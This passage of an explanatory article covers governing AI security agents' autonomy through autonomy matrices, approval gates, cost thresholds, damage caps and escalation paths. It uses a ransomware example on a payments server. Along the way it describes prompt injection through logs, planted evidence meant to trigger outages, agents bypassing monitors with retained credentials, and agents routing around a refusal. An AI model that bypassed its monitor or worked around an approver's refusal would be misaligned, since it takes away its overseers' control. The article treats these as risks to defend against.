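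Deciding beforehand what the agent may do removes most of the conflict between speed and ownership. The need for speed is a reason to decide before an attack, but it doesn't determine who should decide. If the chief operating officer and the head of payments agree in advance that the agent may isolate the server at night under certain conditions, the agent will act just as fast as if the security chief alone had authorised it. Andress and colleagues themselves treat governance as the source of authority, and they want organisations to define which decisions they delegate to automation and which still need a person. So the security chief of the payments company should not authorise the agent alone unless the chief operating officer has delegated that power in writing.

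### The Security Autonomy Matrix

Zeltser, creator of the malware analysis toolkit REMnux, published the Security Autonomy Matrix in 2026 to give security leaders one place to record such grants. The matrix is a table with a row for each workflow in which an AI system acts and its mistakes would be damaging or hard to reverse. Without it, Zeltser argues, a team has to piece together what its agents may do from software settings, written procedures and the memory of whoever set them up.

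He sorts an agent's actions into five classes, because the classes differ in what a mistake costs and whether anyone can undo it.

| Class | What it covers | Example at the payments company |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Querying data | Searching the payments server's logs |
| Write | Changing something that the agent can put back in the same system, without a saved copy | Isolating the server |
| Send | Communicating with anyone outside the team that runs the agent | Emailing the company's bank |
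| Spend | Committing money, credits or computing quota | Renting a replacement server |
| Delete | Removing something, or destroying a state that only a saved copy or a rebuild can restore | Killing a process |

The company then chooses one of five autonomy levels for each class. Zeltser adapted these levels from the ones that the engineering body SAE uses for self-driving cars.

| Level | Who does what | Isolation at 02:10 |
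|---|---|---|
| L0 Manual | A person does all the work | An analyst investigates and isolates the server |
| L1 Advisory | The agent recommends, a person acts | The agent recommends isolation and an analyst gives the command |
| L2 Supervised | The agent acts after a person approves | The agent gives the command once an approver agrees |
| L3 Conditional | The agent acts alone within limits, a person handles the exceptions | The agent isolates the server if the conditions hold, and otherwise asks |
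| L4 Independent | The agent acts alone, a person audits later | The agent isolates the server and someone reviews the log |

The agent gains the most authority between L2 and L3, when it starts to act without a person approving each action. Moving from L1 to L2 changes who gives the command, but a person still makes every decision.

One agent can hold different levels for different classes, and each combination of class and level is a separate grant. For example, an agent might read logs at L4 while a person approves every isolation. Zeltser credits the underlying idea to Raja Parasuraman and colleagues, who proposed in 2000 that designers set the degree of automation separately for each of four functions rather than once for a whole system.

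Each row records five decisions. The first, and the central one, is the autonomy level for each class. The second is the accountable person, who decides whether to renew, raise or lower the agent's grants. Zeltser wants a name and a job title, so that the duty passes to the next holder of the job. The third is the gate, the point at which a person approves an action in advance, overrides it midway or reverses it afterwards. The fourth is the residual risk, the harm that could still happen, and the safeguard that limits it. Finally, the row lists the events that will reopen the decision and the date the row expires.

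Zeltser decides where to place the approval gate by weighing an action's blast radius (how much harm it could do if it is wrong) and its reversibility (whether someone can undo it faster than the harm spreads). In a shorter checklist, Zeltser advises leaders to require approval for any action that has a wide blast radius or can't be undone quickly, however sure the AI sounds.

He makes a further exception for agents that read untrusted content, where attackers can hide instructions. In those workflows he would hold every costly or hard-to-reverse class at L2 or below, or tighten the agent's limits. This exception nearly always applies to security agents, because they read suspicious emails, log entries and files, many of which an attacker wrote or influenced.

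### Why isolation is a Write and killing a process is a Delete

To tell a Write from a Delete, Zeltser lists every change the action makes inside the system where the agent is working and considers whether the agent could undo each one there with the authority it already has. The action is a Write if the agent could undo all of them, and a Delete otherwise.

Isolation cuts a machine off the network and, in Zeltser's account, changes nothing else. The agent can reconnect the machine through the same endpoint software, so isolation is a Write. Killing a process stops a program and destroys whatever it held in memory. The operating system can restart the program, but nothing can recover that memory, so killing a process is a Delete, even if the process was only an unresponsive web server. On the payments server, the ransomware's memory may be the only evidence of what it was doing.

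Zeltser classifies quarantining a file as a Delete because the agent can restore the file only from the quarantine store. He reasons that if a saved copy changed the classification, a team could reclassify any dangerous action by adding a backup, and would discover that the action was a Delete only when the backup failed. The backup belongs in the action's row as a safeguard.

A cautious company might let an agent isolate machines but leave their release to a person. The agent could not then undo the isolation with its own authority, so the test, read literally, would make isolation a Delete, although the machine would have lost nothing. The company can avoid this by also authorising the agent to release machines, with a person's approval each time.

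The test also covers only effects on the system in which the agent acts. The agent can reconnect the payments server in seconds, but customers whose cards failed overnight may have gone elsewhere. Isolation can also occasionally destroy data, because some malware, as NIST warns, encrypts the disk when it loses its connection. Isolating an office laptop and isolating the payments server are both Writes, so any difference in how they are handled has to be set at the gate.

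In Zeltser's sample row for endpoint isolation, which uses invented values, a detection starts the workflow. The agent reads at L4 and isolates machines at L2, so an analyst approves each isolation. The incident response lead must approve isolating a server or more than five workstations. The manager of the security operations centre is accountable, with an on-call incident response lead after hours.

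The remaining risk in this row is that the agent could isolate a machine the business depends on. Every isolation therefore pages the on-call lead, and the help desk can release a wrongly isolated machine within minutes. Two false isolations in a quarter would keep the grant at L2, or return it to L2 if it had been raised. A quarter in which every isolation was accurate would be grounds for L3, but only for high-confidence detections and for no more than five workstations per incident. Isolating any server would still require the incident response lead's approval.

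Everyone in this row who can approve an isolation works in security, which is probably fine for workstations. For the payments server, the incident response lead's approval is valid only to the extent that the company has given that lead authority over card payments. The matrix has no column for the source of an approver's authority, so the payments company would have to add one.

### How a grant rises, falls and expires

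In a summary of his approach published by SANS, a security training organisation, Zeltser says that an agent earns autonomy through its track record, can lose it, and holds it only until a set date. He compares this to the training of doctors, who perform procedures under supervision before performing them alone.

Under the checklist, raising the level requires explicit limits, a business reason and the accountable person's approval, as well as a good record. The grant falls when one of the events in the row occurs, such as the two false isolations. A significant change to the agent's underlying model should also reopen the decision, because the grant was based on the agent's record under the old model and the agent may behave differently under the new one.

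Expiry covers the cases that nobody notices. When a row reaches its expiry date, every grant above L2 drops to L2 until the accountable person renews it based on the agent's recent record. Grants at L2 or below do not change, since a person already approves or performs those actions. Zeltser suggests matching the expiry date to an existing cycle, such as the organisation's annual policy review, and gives blast radius as the main reason to choose a different period. ISC2 (2026), a professional body for security staff, gives some support for setting an expiry date. It reports that organisations commonly configure AI tools before and during deployment but revise the settings much less often afterwards.

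After expiry, a person has to approve even the agent's reads. Zeltser intends this friction to make the accountable person renew the row, revise it or retire the agent from the work. However, people may discover a forgotten renewal in the middle of an attack, when an agent that could search logs freely the day before needs permission for each query. He therefore recommends tracking overdue renewals. He also recommends counting renewals for which the accountable person recorded no evidence, because a run of those means the expiry dates have become a formality.

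### Two alternatives to the matrix

In *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025) also use five levels, from manual work to full autonomy, and tie each to a human role and a threshold of trust for the task. The level can change with the task's complexity, its importance to the business and the trust the decision requires. They illustrated the framework in a simulated network with the "AI-Avatar", a ChatGPT-based assistant they had trained over two years with material that included war games and attack exercises. They report that it reduced analysts' workload and made the security team more efficient.

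Mohsin and colleagues organise their framework by the functions of a security team, such as monitoring, alert triage and incident response, while Zeltser organises his by what an action does. The difference matters at 02:10 because isolating the server and killing the ransomware process are both incident response but carry different risks. A level tied to trust measures how far people can rely on the assistant, but the head of payments could trust an agent completely without having authorised it to stop card payments.

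Rob Fuller's Standing Authority Matrix is simpler. Standing authority lets an agent take a defined action without asking each time. As Zeltser describes it, every action in Fuller's table must be "small and reversible by design". The table also lists who approved each action and how to undo it. The agent takes qualifying actions alone, and all others need human approval. Isolating one office laptop would probably qualify. Isolating the payments server is technically reversible but not small, so it would still need human approval.

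A list like Fuller's is easier to check than a table of levels because it has only two outcomes. But an attacker can study any fixed list of automatic responses. C4ISRNET's *In an evaporating OODA loop, time is of the essence* (2020), an opinion piece, warned that automated attacks could probe pre-authorised responses and learn to avoid triggering them. The limits in Zeltser's sample row have the same weakness, because an attacker who learns that the agent can contain at most five workstations on its own has a reason to infect a sixth.

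### Whether an agent can earn authority

Most people who run these systems like the idea of gradual expansion. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job*, for example, describes how the company usually enables a small group, watches the data on how an agent behaves and then expands access. It is hard to decide what a good record proves.

Suppose the agent isolated 20 laptops in a quarter and was right each time. An agent that is wrong 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of doing this (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05). A quarter without errors can therefore be fairly weak evidence of the agent's reliability on laptops, and it is even weaker evidence of its reliability on the payments server, which it may never have isolated.

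Zhang and Zhang (2026) argue in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* that evidence of competence shows how well an agent is likely to use its authority, but not that it will resist an attacker who hides instructions in its input. More data would not remove this objection, because reliability is an average over the cases the agent happened to meet, whereas an attacker chooses the case. The agent also often produces the evidence itself, through its logs and test results, so a larger grant of authority may depend on records the agent helped create.

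Their July 2026 paper proposes a fixed ceiling, which they call *B*. This is the set of all effects that the agent could ever have authority to cause under a grant. At any moment only part of it is active. If *Q* is the authority proposed for the agent and *P* is the authority it actually receives, a monitor outside the agent's control sets

*P* = *Q* ∩ *B*,

which means that the agent receives only those parts of the proposal that also lie within the ceiling. The monitor can reduce *P* at any time. It can expand *P* only when evidence specified in the grant is present, and no evidence can change *B*. That takes a new grant from a person.

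For the payments company, *B* might contain isolating office laptops and disabling staff accounts, with only laptop isolation active at the start. After a good year, someone proposes adding staff accounts and the payments server. Disabling staff accounts can become active because it is in *B*, but actions on the payments server are outside *B* and stay excluded however many good years have passed.

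Zhang and Zhang prove that an agent cannot cause protected effects beyond the ceiling, however much it changes. The proof is short. For any action that the monitor admits,

actual effects ⊆ requested effects ⊆ *P* ⊆ *B*.

Each link depends on an assumption that a real company could easily break. Every protected action has to pass through the monitor, but an agent that kept its own Machine.Isolate credential could bypass it by calling Defender directly. The request also has to cover everything the action does. Microsoft's isolation call triggers a different action on devices that Defender does not manage, so a monitor with rules only for isolation would approve the wrong action.

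The ceiling limits what an agent can do, but it does not establish that the agent is still the one the company assessed. Each grant in their model therefore lists the kinds of change under which it remains valid. Any other change suspends the grant, even if the agent's request is small. They describe six kinds of change: to the agent's model, instructions and memory; to its tools; to its use of other agents; to the phase of its task; to the sources that influence it; and to the controls that enforce its limits. A change of phase can matter even when the agent stays the same, because the next action, such as isolating the payments server during the month-end batch, may have larger consequences.

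This goes further than Zeltser's rule about new models, because an agent can change while its model and version number stay the same. For example, it changes when it saves a line from an attacker's log file as a permanent note to itself.

The objection does not defeat Zeltser's matrix. Zhang and Zhang accept gradual expansion beneath a limit and object only when performance can raise the limit. The matrix meets their requirement for a fresh human decision because only the accountable person can raise a level. However, the protection depends on how carefully that person reviews each promotion. If the security chief approves every promotion after a glance at the agent's own logs, the agent's performance is in practice raising the limit. Zhang and Zhang would want at least one piece of evidence that the agent cannot produce, such as an independent test.

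The paper presents a formal model and contains no measurements, so it does not show how often agents change in ways that matter or how much work the suspensions would cause. It also acknowledges that choosing the ceiling remains a matter of policy. The guarantee means little if the ceiling is too high, and the agent has to keep stopping if it is too low.

The idea does help with the dispute between the security chief and the head of payments. The chief operating officer and the head of payments can jointly set the ceiling for the payments server, since they hold the power over card payments. The security chief can then raise and lower the agent's active authority below that ceiling, based on a judgement of how well the agent works.

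### An invented grant for the payments server

The following grant and its limits are invented. The grant uses Zeltser's five decisions and adds two entries, one for the source of the authority and one for its upper limit.

| Entry | Decision |
|---|---|
| Workflow | Ransomware alert on the card payments server |
| Source of authority | The board's policy lets the chief operating officer interrupt any service and delegate that power to managers and agents. The chief operating officer signs this grant with the agreement of the head of payments |
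| Autonomy now | Read L4: searches this server's logs and alerts. Write L2: isolates or releases the server. Send L3: pages the approvers named below and nobody else. Spend L0: a person arranges any replacement server. Delete L2: kills a suspicious process |
| Ceiling | Isolation may rise to L3 only for cases in which a second detection tool confirms encryption, and never in the last two days of the month or during a payment batch. Release and all other classes stay at their present levels |
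| Accountable person | The security chief |
| Gate | The duty manager for payments approves isolation and release, with the on-call operations director as deputy. The on-call incident response lead approves killing a process and can stop the agent at any time |
| Residual risk and safeguard | A wrong isolation stops card payments until someone releases the server, and a late one lets encryption spread. The endpoint software also pages the on-call analyst directly |
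| Grounds for raising | Two exercises run by people outside the agent's team, including planted instructions, with no wrong isolation |
| Grounds for lowering | One wrong isolation returns Write to L1. A change to the agent's model, tools, stored instructions or approval rule suspends the whole grant |
| Expiry | 31 March 2027 |

The Send entry is easy to get wrong. The duty manager for payments works outside the team that runs the agent, so paging them counts as a Send under Zeltser's definition. If the company had set Send to L2 as a precaution, the agent would have needed someone's approval before it could page the manager to ask for approval.

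If nobody renews the grant in the same entry by 31 March, Send drops from L3 to L2 and the agent can no longer wake anyone on its own. The endpoint software therefore pages the on-call analyst separately, regardless of the grant's status.

The exercises are included because of Zhang and Zhang's objection. The payments server will probably produce too few real alerts to build a track record, and the agent's own logs would be poor evidence anyway. People outside the team can run as many tests of the agent, using false alarms and hidden instructions, as the company is willing to pay for.

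Under this grant, the agent may search the logs and page the duty manager at 02:10, but it has no authority to isolate the server until the duty manager or the deputy agrees. If the security chief later raises isolation to L3, the agent could isolate the server without approval once a second tool had confirmed the encryption, except on the last night of the month.

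## Setting the thresholds for acting without approval

The conditions in the hypothetical grant, such as confirmation by a second detection tool, set the threshold at which an agent must stop acting alone and ask a person. Many companies probably choose their thresholds by instinct. The payments company can also calculate one, because its staff can estimate how much money a mistaken or late isolation would cost.

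### What the decision depends on

The probability of compromise is the chance that an attacker is on the machine, given the alert and anything else the agent has found. The higher it is, the stronger the case for isolating the machine immediately.

The harm from wrongly isolating a machine depends partly on its importance, meaning what the business loses while it is offline. Blast radius also includes the harm to everything that relies on the machine. A server that checks passwords may generate no revenue itself, but if the agent disconnects it, nobody can log in to the systems that use it.

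Reversibility limits how long that harm lasts. If the help desk can release a laptop in ten minutes, a mistake interrupts its user's work only briefly. Reconnecting the payments server is just as quick, but it won't bring back lost sales.

An attacker does more damage while the agent waits for an answer. Some of that damage is permanent, because nobody can force the attacker to give up copied data.

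The threshold should also depend on how many actions the agent has already taken. Wrongly isolating one laptop is a nuisance, but if the agent is about to isolate its five-hundredth laptop in an hour, either the company is in serious trouble or the detection is faulty, and a person should investigate in either case.

Sasha Slankamenac, an AI architect at the technology company Dariel, told IT-Online that he decides what to automate based on the consequences of each action. An agent can gather evidence or isolate one endpoint with little or no approval, but its authority should narrow as actions become harder to reverse, have wider effects or change who has access to what. This order is sensible, but the company still has to decide how sure the agent must be before it takes each action.

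### A rule for acting or asking

Let *p* be the probability that a machine is compromised and *C* the cost of isolating a clean machine. Let *L* be the loss from waiting for approval while an attacker is active, and *r* the cost of having a person review the case. Suppose for now that the approver always decides correctly.

If the agent acts at once, it makes a mistake only when the machine is clean. The expected cost of acting is therefore

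(1 − *p*)*C*.

If the agent asks, the company pays *r* every time. The approver refuses when the machine is clean, so nothing more is lost. When the machine is compromised, the approver agrees, but the attacker has had extra time. The expected cost of asking is

*r* + *pL*.

The outage that follows a correct isolation appears in neither expression, because the company pays for it either way. Acting at once is cheaper when (1 − *p*)*C* < *r* + *pL*, which rearranges to

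*p* > (*C* − *r*)/(*C* + *L*).

The burden of review, *r*, is usually small, so the threshold is roughly *C* / (*C* + *L*). If a wrong isolation and a delay would do equal harm, the agent should act once compromise is more likely than not. If *r* is larger than *C*, the threshold falls below zero and asking for approval is never worthwhile.

The table applies the rule to invented figures, with a review cost of $50 throughout.

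| Machine | Cost of a wrong isolation (*C*) | Loss from waiting (*L*) | Threshold for acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office laptop | $500 | $20,000 | 2.2% |
| Payments server | $400,000 | $200,000 | 66.7% |
| Payments server, slow approver | $400,000 | $1,000,000 | 28.6% |
| Payments server at month-end | $2,000,000 | $200,000 | 90.9% |
| Payments server with a standby that takes over | $10,000 | $200,000 | 4.7% |

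For the laptop, the threshold is (500 − 50)/(500 + 20,000), or about 2.2%, so the agent should isolate it on a slight suspicion. For the payments server on an ordinary night, the agent needs to be about two-thirds sure before acting.

### From an alert to a probability

Suppose the detection software catches 99% of real compromises and raises a false alarm on 1% of clean cases. The probability that an alert is real also depends on the base rate, the share of examined cases that are real compromises, so it is not necessarily 99%.

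If the base rate is 0.5%, then 100 of every 20,000 cases are compromised, and the software raises 99 correct alerts. It also raises 199 false ones, which is 1% of the 19,900 clean cases. Only 99 of the 298 alerts are real, so

*p* = 99/298 ≈ 33%.

At 33%, the agent should isolate the laptop immediately but ask before acting on the server. Acting immediately on the server would cost about $267,000 on average, while asking first would cost about $66,500. For the laptop, acting immediately would cost about $334 and asking first about $6,700.

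The same arithmetic shows why the grant requires a second detection tool. If that tool has the same error rates and errs independently of the first, its confirmation raises *p* from 33% to about 98%. But the errors may not be independent. A nightly backup job that encrypts files could set off both tools, and the second alert would then add very little evidence.

Harmless activity of this kind accounts for many real alerts. *True attacks, attack attempts, or benign triggers*, a study of a working security operations centre, found that analysts faced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. About 0.01% of alerts related to true attacks, 27% were attempts that compromised nothing, and 49% were "benign triggers", in which the software correctly matched an event that had a legitimate business explanation. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic interviewed 21 practitioners, who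 attributed most of their apparent false positives to benign triggers.

A published false-positive rate is therefore hard to use unless its publisher explains what counts as false. Microsoft and the research firm Omdia reported in State of the SOC 2026 that 46% of all alerts were false positives, but the other 54% were not necessarily all compromises. An alert about a real attack that failed is a true positive, but isolating the server in response could still be a $400,000 mistake. The payments company needs to know how often past alerts of this kind turned out to be compromises.

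The rate also depends on where in the process it is measured. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes a service that produces more than 14 million leads a day and about 36,000 customer notifications a year, or one notification for roughly every 140,000 leads. The value of *p* should therefore be very different for a raw lead than for a notification that has passed through this filtering.

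At 0.01%, a raw alert falls far below even the laptop's threshold. Under the rule, the agent would ask a person about every one, at a cost of $1.2 million a day for 24,000 alerts. The rule gives this absurd answer because it compares only acting with asking, and most raw alerts should lead to neither. If *M* is the loss when nobody responds to a real attack, asking is better than dismissing the alert only when

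*p* > *r*/(*M* − *L*).

With an invented *M* of $100,000 for the laptop, this gives about 0.06%. The agent can dismiss an alert below that level, ask between 0.06% and 2.2%, and isolate the laptop above 2.2%.

The cost of review also depends on how often the agent asks for approval. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) describes a survey in which teams averaged seven people and 4,330 alerts a day, and investigated 37% of them. If all seven worked every day, each would investigate about 229 alerts a day, or one every two minutes of an eight-hour shift. Crogl sponsored the survey and sells an AI product for this work, so it had a reason to want a large number. But for a team anywhere near that busy, reviewing one more case costs more than $50, because it delays the cases behind it.

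At 33%, two of every three laptops the agent isolates are clean. This is still worthwhile in the example because 199 wrong isolations cost $99,500, while 99 correct ones avoid $1.98 million in delay losses. Slankamenac suggests, as an estimate rather than a measurement, that leaders might accept mistakes in perhaps one or two percent of automatic actions, which is far stricter than the rule. One explanation is that the $500 cost of a wrong isolation leaves out how employees react. Those who lose several mornings to false alarms will press to have the agent switched off, and the company would then lose the benefit of its correct isolations as well.

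### What waiting costs

The loss from waiting depends on how fast the attacker moves and how long the approver takes. CrowdStrike (2026) measures attackers' speed by breakout time, the period between an intruder's first access and their move to another system. The average for criminal groups in 2025 was 29 minutes, which CrowdStrike describes as a 65% increase in speed over 2024.

ReliaQuest's *Threat actors achieve lateral movement in as little as 4 minutes* (2026) reports an average of 34 minutes for the same step, down from 48 in 2024. Both companies sell automated defence and draw mainly on data from their own customers, but their averages are reassuringly close.

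In the fastest cases in Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), attackers took 72 minutes from first access to copying data out. ReliaQuest's fastest case took six minutes. Help Net Security's *An average of 8 minutes is all hackers need to log in* (2026) reports that, across 27 cases, the security company Elastic found attackers using stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after infection.

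Criminal groups often specialise, so one breaks in and hands its access to another that deploys ransomware. *M-Trends 2026*, the annual report of Google's incident-response firm Mandiant (Kutscher, 2026), puts the median time before that hand-off at 22 seconds in 2025, down from more than eight hours in 2022. The first group now often installs the second group's malware during the initial infection, so the figure doesn't show that a second intruder went to work within 22 seconds. The pattern appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Even so, a minor malware alert on a laptop may be the start of a ransomware attack, which raises *L* for alerts that a company might otherwise leave until morning.

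The 2025 averages may already be obsolete because attackers are using AI agents. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said that an intruder working by hand typically issued up to 40 commands an hour, while one group's agents could exceed 1,500, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026). CrowdStrike observed roughly 45 attacks by such agents in September 2026 and 126 in October before the month ended.

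In Mandiant's 2025 cases, however, the median time that intruders spent inside a network before anyone noticed rose from 11 days to 14. Kutscher does not regard 2025 as the year in which AI directly caused breaches, and Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) found no major change for practical defence. These findings are compatible with the evidence of fast attacks, since an intruder can stay hidden for two weeks and then encrypt everything in an hour.

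For its *L* at 02:10, the company needs to know how quickly the encryption could spread from the payments server to other machines. That depends on the company's own network, and the company can find out only by testing it. None of the figures above measures this, because breakout time starts at first access, and the intruder may have broken out long before ransomware starts encrypting files.

Defenders' delays are easier to measure. Using data from more than 1,600 exercises and assessments, Cyberbit (2026), which sells attack exercises, found that teams took a median of 62 minutes to detect an attack and another 71 to make their first response. Responding to a real attack can take much longer. In September 2026, attackers used AI agents against the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure. The institute detected the intrusion in 19 minutes but needed 19 hours to prepare a first response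 and another nine to contain the attack, according to *Скорость автоматизированных атак растёт* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

Suppose an attacker does $20,000 of damage for every minute the agent waits. A ten-minute approval gives the original *L* of $200,000, and a 50-minute approval raises it to $1,000,000. The server's threshold then falls from 66.7% to 28.6%. *p* is still 33%, so the agent should now isolate the server without waiting for approval. The switch happens when approval takes about 40 minutes. The exact minute matters little, because real damage probably comes in jumps as ransomware reaches one important machine after another.

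The company would save far more by finding an approver who answers quickly than by lowering the agent's threshold for acting without approval. When approval takes 50 minutes, asking costs about $332,000 on average, and acting at once costs $267,000. When approval takes ten minutes, asking costs about $66,500.

### Who can estimate the cost of an outage

Security staff can estimate *p* from their records, and they know more than anyone else about how quickly an attack might spread. They can't work out *C* from their software, because it depends on how many sales the company makes at two in the morning, what its contracts require it to pay after an outage, and how many customers leave for good.

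A wrong guess about the cost of an outage can reverse the decision. If the security team assumed $50,000, it would set the server's threshold at 20%, and the agent would stop card payments on a 33% alert. The agent should have asked for approval first if the true cost was $400,000.

Priyesh Bansal, who leads identity and security products at the chip company Cerebras, told SC Media (2026) that an agent may correctly identify an anomaly but not know enough about the business to understand the consequences of acting on it. He said even a sound fix often has to wait until the security team has worked out with engineers which other systems depend on the one it wants to change.

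Slankamenac's division of the work fits the formula. Leadership decides which processes are too important to interrupt and which can withstand immediate action by an agent, and security specialists then configure the controls to match. At the payments company, the head of payments and the finance department would supply *C*, preferably from records of earlier outages, since the head of payments has a reason to overstate it. They would also have to help estimate *L*, because the damage from a spreading attack includes business losses in other departments.

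They will probably need more than one threshold. If a wrong isolation costs $2,000,000 at month-end, the threshold rises to 90.9%. A standby server that takes over card payments might cut the cost to $10,000 and the threshold to 4.7%. Buying a standby could therefore be a cheaper way to settle whether the agent can act without approval than a long argument about its accuracy.

Management may also want to be stricter than the formula. With two independent detections, a *p* of 98% would exceed even the month-end threshold, but the invented grant forbids the agent to act alone at month-end. The formula treats a 2% chance of losing $2,000,000 as equivalent to a certain loss of $40,000. A chief operating officer may reasonably disagree, especially if the 98% depends on an untested assumption that the two tools don't make the same mistakes.

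### Where the rule fails

An agent can easily get *p* wrong. A well-calibrated agent is right about 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, argues that current AI systems are not well calibrated. They write almost as fluently without good grounds as with them, and their stated confidence is only weakly related to their reliability. If the payments agent reports 90% confidence in alerts when only a third of them are real, its confidence will exceed the server's threshold every time, and it will be wrong in two cases out of three.

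The company should therefore calculate *p* from what happened after earlier alerts instead of accepting the agent's own figure. It may have too few alerts on payments servers to do this precisely, but a rough range is often enough. If *p* could be anywhere between 10% and 60%, the agent should still isolate the laptop and, on an ordinary night with a quick approver, ask for approval before acting on the server.

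Approvers make mistakes too. Suppose an approver wrongly refuses a share *a* of isolations when the attack is real and wrongly approves a share *b* when the machine is clean. If *M* is again the loss when nobody responds to a real attack, the threshold becomes

*p* > ((1 − *b*)*C* − *r*)/((1 − *b*)*C* + *L* + *a*(*M* − *L*)).

When *a* is 10%, *b* is 20% and *M* is $3,000,000, the payments server's threshold falls from 66.7% to 40%. Both kinds of error lower the threshold because waiting for an approver's decision is less useful when the approver may be wrong.

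Taken literally, this means that a company with careless approvers should give its agent more freedom. That would be safe only if *p* were sound, and the poor information that misled the approver may have misled the agent too. Helping the approver makes more sense. Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) found that analysts using an AI investigation tool on simulated cases were 22–29% more accurate and finished 45–61% faster, though it tested only one product, from the vendor Dropzone AI. If the approver sees only a summary written by the agent requesting approval, a mistake in the summary can easily lead to a mistaken approval.

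An attacker can cause a more serious failure by planting fake signs of ransomware to make the agent stop card payments. The detection software's 1% false-alarm rate applies to ordinary clean activity, not to activity designed to look like ransomware. The attacker can also time the outage to do the most harm.

A lower threshold makes this easier for the attacker. If the company has lowered the server's threshold to 28.6% because its approver is slow, the attacker's evidence needs to be only moderately convincing. A second tool helps if the attacker can't influence what it reads, but two tools that read the same planted log entry may both be wrong. Zeltser advises requiring approval for costly actions when an agent reads untrusted content. This is a sensible exception to the formula, even on nights when the formula favours acting without approval.

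### Limits on the total damage

The formula considers one machine at a time, so it can fail badly when one error affects many machines. Suppose a faulty detection update flags 5,000 clean office laptops in the same minute. If the agent assigns each alert its usual 33% probability, it will isolate every laptop, at a cost of $2.5 million. Requiring the agent to ask for approval after five isolations would limit the cost to $2,500.

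Part of the error is in *p*, because the 33% came from ordinary nights, when false alarms on different laptops were mostly unrelated. When thousands of laptops raise the same alert at once, a bad update becomes a much more likely explanation. The $2.5 million is probably too low as well. One employee without a laptop can borrow another, but if 5,000 employees have no laptops, the company may close for the day. Asking for approval also costs very little per machine in this case, because one person can review the whole batch for $50.

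If ransomware really has reached 100 laptops, the cap leaves 95 of them waiting for approval, which could cost $1.9 million at $20,000 each. The company can reduce this loss by letting the approver approve a larger batch once the first few cases are confirmed. It should keep the cap low only if someone can respond to approval requests quickly.

The company also has to decide what the cap applies to. If it allows five isolations per incident, an agent that treats one faulty update as 1,000 separate incidents could isolate all 5,000 laptops. If 20 agents each have a cap of five, they could isolate 100 between them. A single cap on total isolations by all agents over a fixed period, such as an hour, prevents both problems.

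A cap limits what OpenAI calls an agent's "maximum completed effect", the most consequential outcome the agent can produce before another independent decision is required. This differs from the agent's reachable surface, which is everything it can access, change or contact, and from its effective blast radius, which is the harm still possible after security controls have taken effect.

Without a cap, the payments agent can disconnect every machine it has permission to isolate, including the payments server. With a cap of five and a separate approval for servers, it can disconnect at most five laptops without approval. This limit doesn't depend on *p*, so it still holds when the agent is overconfident or an attacker has written the log it is reading.

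The limit covers only the actions the company includes in it. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that reads customer cases and drafts replies. A person may have to approve each reply before the agent sends it, but by then it has already read the sensitive records. OpenAI also advises testing capabilities in combination. A security agent can isolate five laptops and disable five accounts while staying within a low cap on each action, but if they belong to the people on call that night, nobody may be left to approve or reverse anything.

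The next decision also has to be independent, because a second AI agent that reads the same misleading log may repeat the first one's mistake. OpenAI accepts that a review model can recommend escalation, but says such advisory checks should never be the only protection against effects that must not happen automatically.

Management can turn this into a budget. If managers will accept at most $5,000 of damage from mistaken laptop isolations overnight, the cap is ten isolations. That budget cannot cover the payments server. If the security chief raises the grant so that the agent may isolate the server without approval, the maximum completed effect on an ordinary night rises to at least $400,000, however strong the evidence must be before the agent acts. The chief operating officer and the head of payments should see that figure before they agree to a ceiling that allows it.

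## How a decision reaches a person who can make it

Under the hypothetical grant, the payments agent must get approval from the duty manager for payments or the on-call operations director before isolating the server. The rule helps only if one of them answers before the ransomware spreads and can tell a good request from a bad one, even at two in the morning.

### From the alert to the isolated server

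An escalation path lists the people a decision passes to, in order, with time limits and deputies. For example, a company might give the duty manager five minutes to answer before the request also goes to the operations director, and allow 15 minutes in all.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:10 | The endpoint software raises the alert and pages the on-call analyst. The agent starts searching the server's logs |
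| 02:12 | The agent finds thousands of renamed files, but no second tool confirms encryption. It asks the duty manager to approve isolation and pages the incident response lead |
| 02:15 | The analyst reads the original alert and checks that the nightly backup, which also encrypts files, finished at 01:30 |
| 02:17 | The duty manager has not answered, so the request also goes to the operations director |
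| 02:19 | The incident lead joins and advises that the attack is probably real |
| 02:21 | The operations director answers, checks that no payment batch is running and approves isolation |
| 02:22 | The agent sends the command |
| 02:23 | The endpoint software reports that the server is off the network |

The agent sends this request because its grant requires it to ask before isolating this server, however confident it is. For an office laptop, the agent might instead ask because the evidence is weak or because this would be the sixth isolation within the hour.

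While it waits, the agent can keep reading logs and looking for signs that the attack is spreading, but it can't isolate the server or kill the suspicious process. If it has a separate grant for laptops, it can isolate any laptop that shows the same signs, which limits the damage without interrupting card payments. It should add new findings to the open request instead of sending the director a separate message for each one.

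The request should open with the consequence, which is that card payments will stop until someone releases the server. The director also needs the original alert, the reasons to doubt it, a list of what the agent could not check, and the time the request expires.

Getting an approval took nine of the thirteen minutes. If the agent had also paged the director at 02:12, the approval might have come at 02:16. At the $20,000 a minute assumed earlier, that would save $100,000 in a real attack, though it would mean waking two people. But two approvers can disagree, and an agent refused by one should not be free to wait for approval from the other. The simplest rule is that a refusal from either stands until the chief operating officer overrules it or new evidence justifies a new request.

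A refusal also has to rule out the outcome that the person wants to prevent. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, agents are designed to look for another way to proceed when a request is denied. If the manager refuses isolation, the agent might disable the account that the payment software runs under, which would also stop card payments. The manager's refusal should therefore cover any action that would take card payments offline.

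The same two approvers decide when to reconnect the server. The incident lead should first confirm that it is clean, since a manager who is losing sales has a strong incentive to reconnect it early. If the alert is false, the manager can approve reconnecting it within a minute.

### Who is entitled to accept the outage

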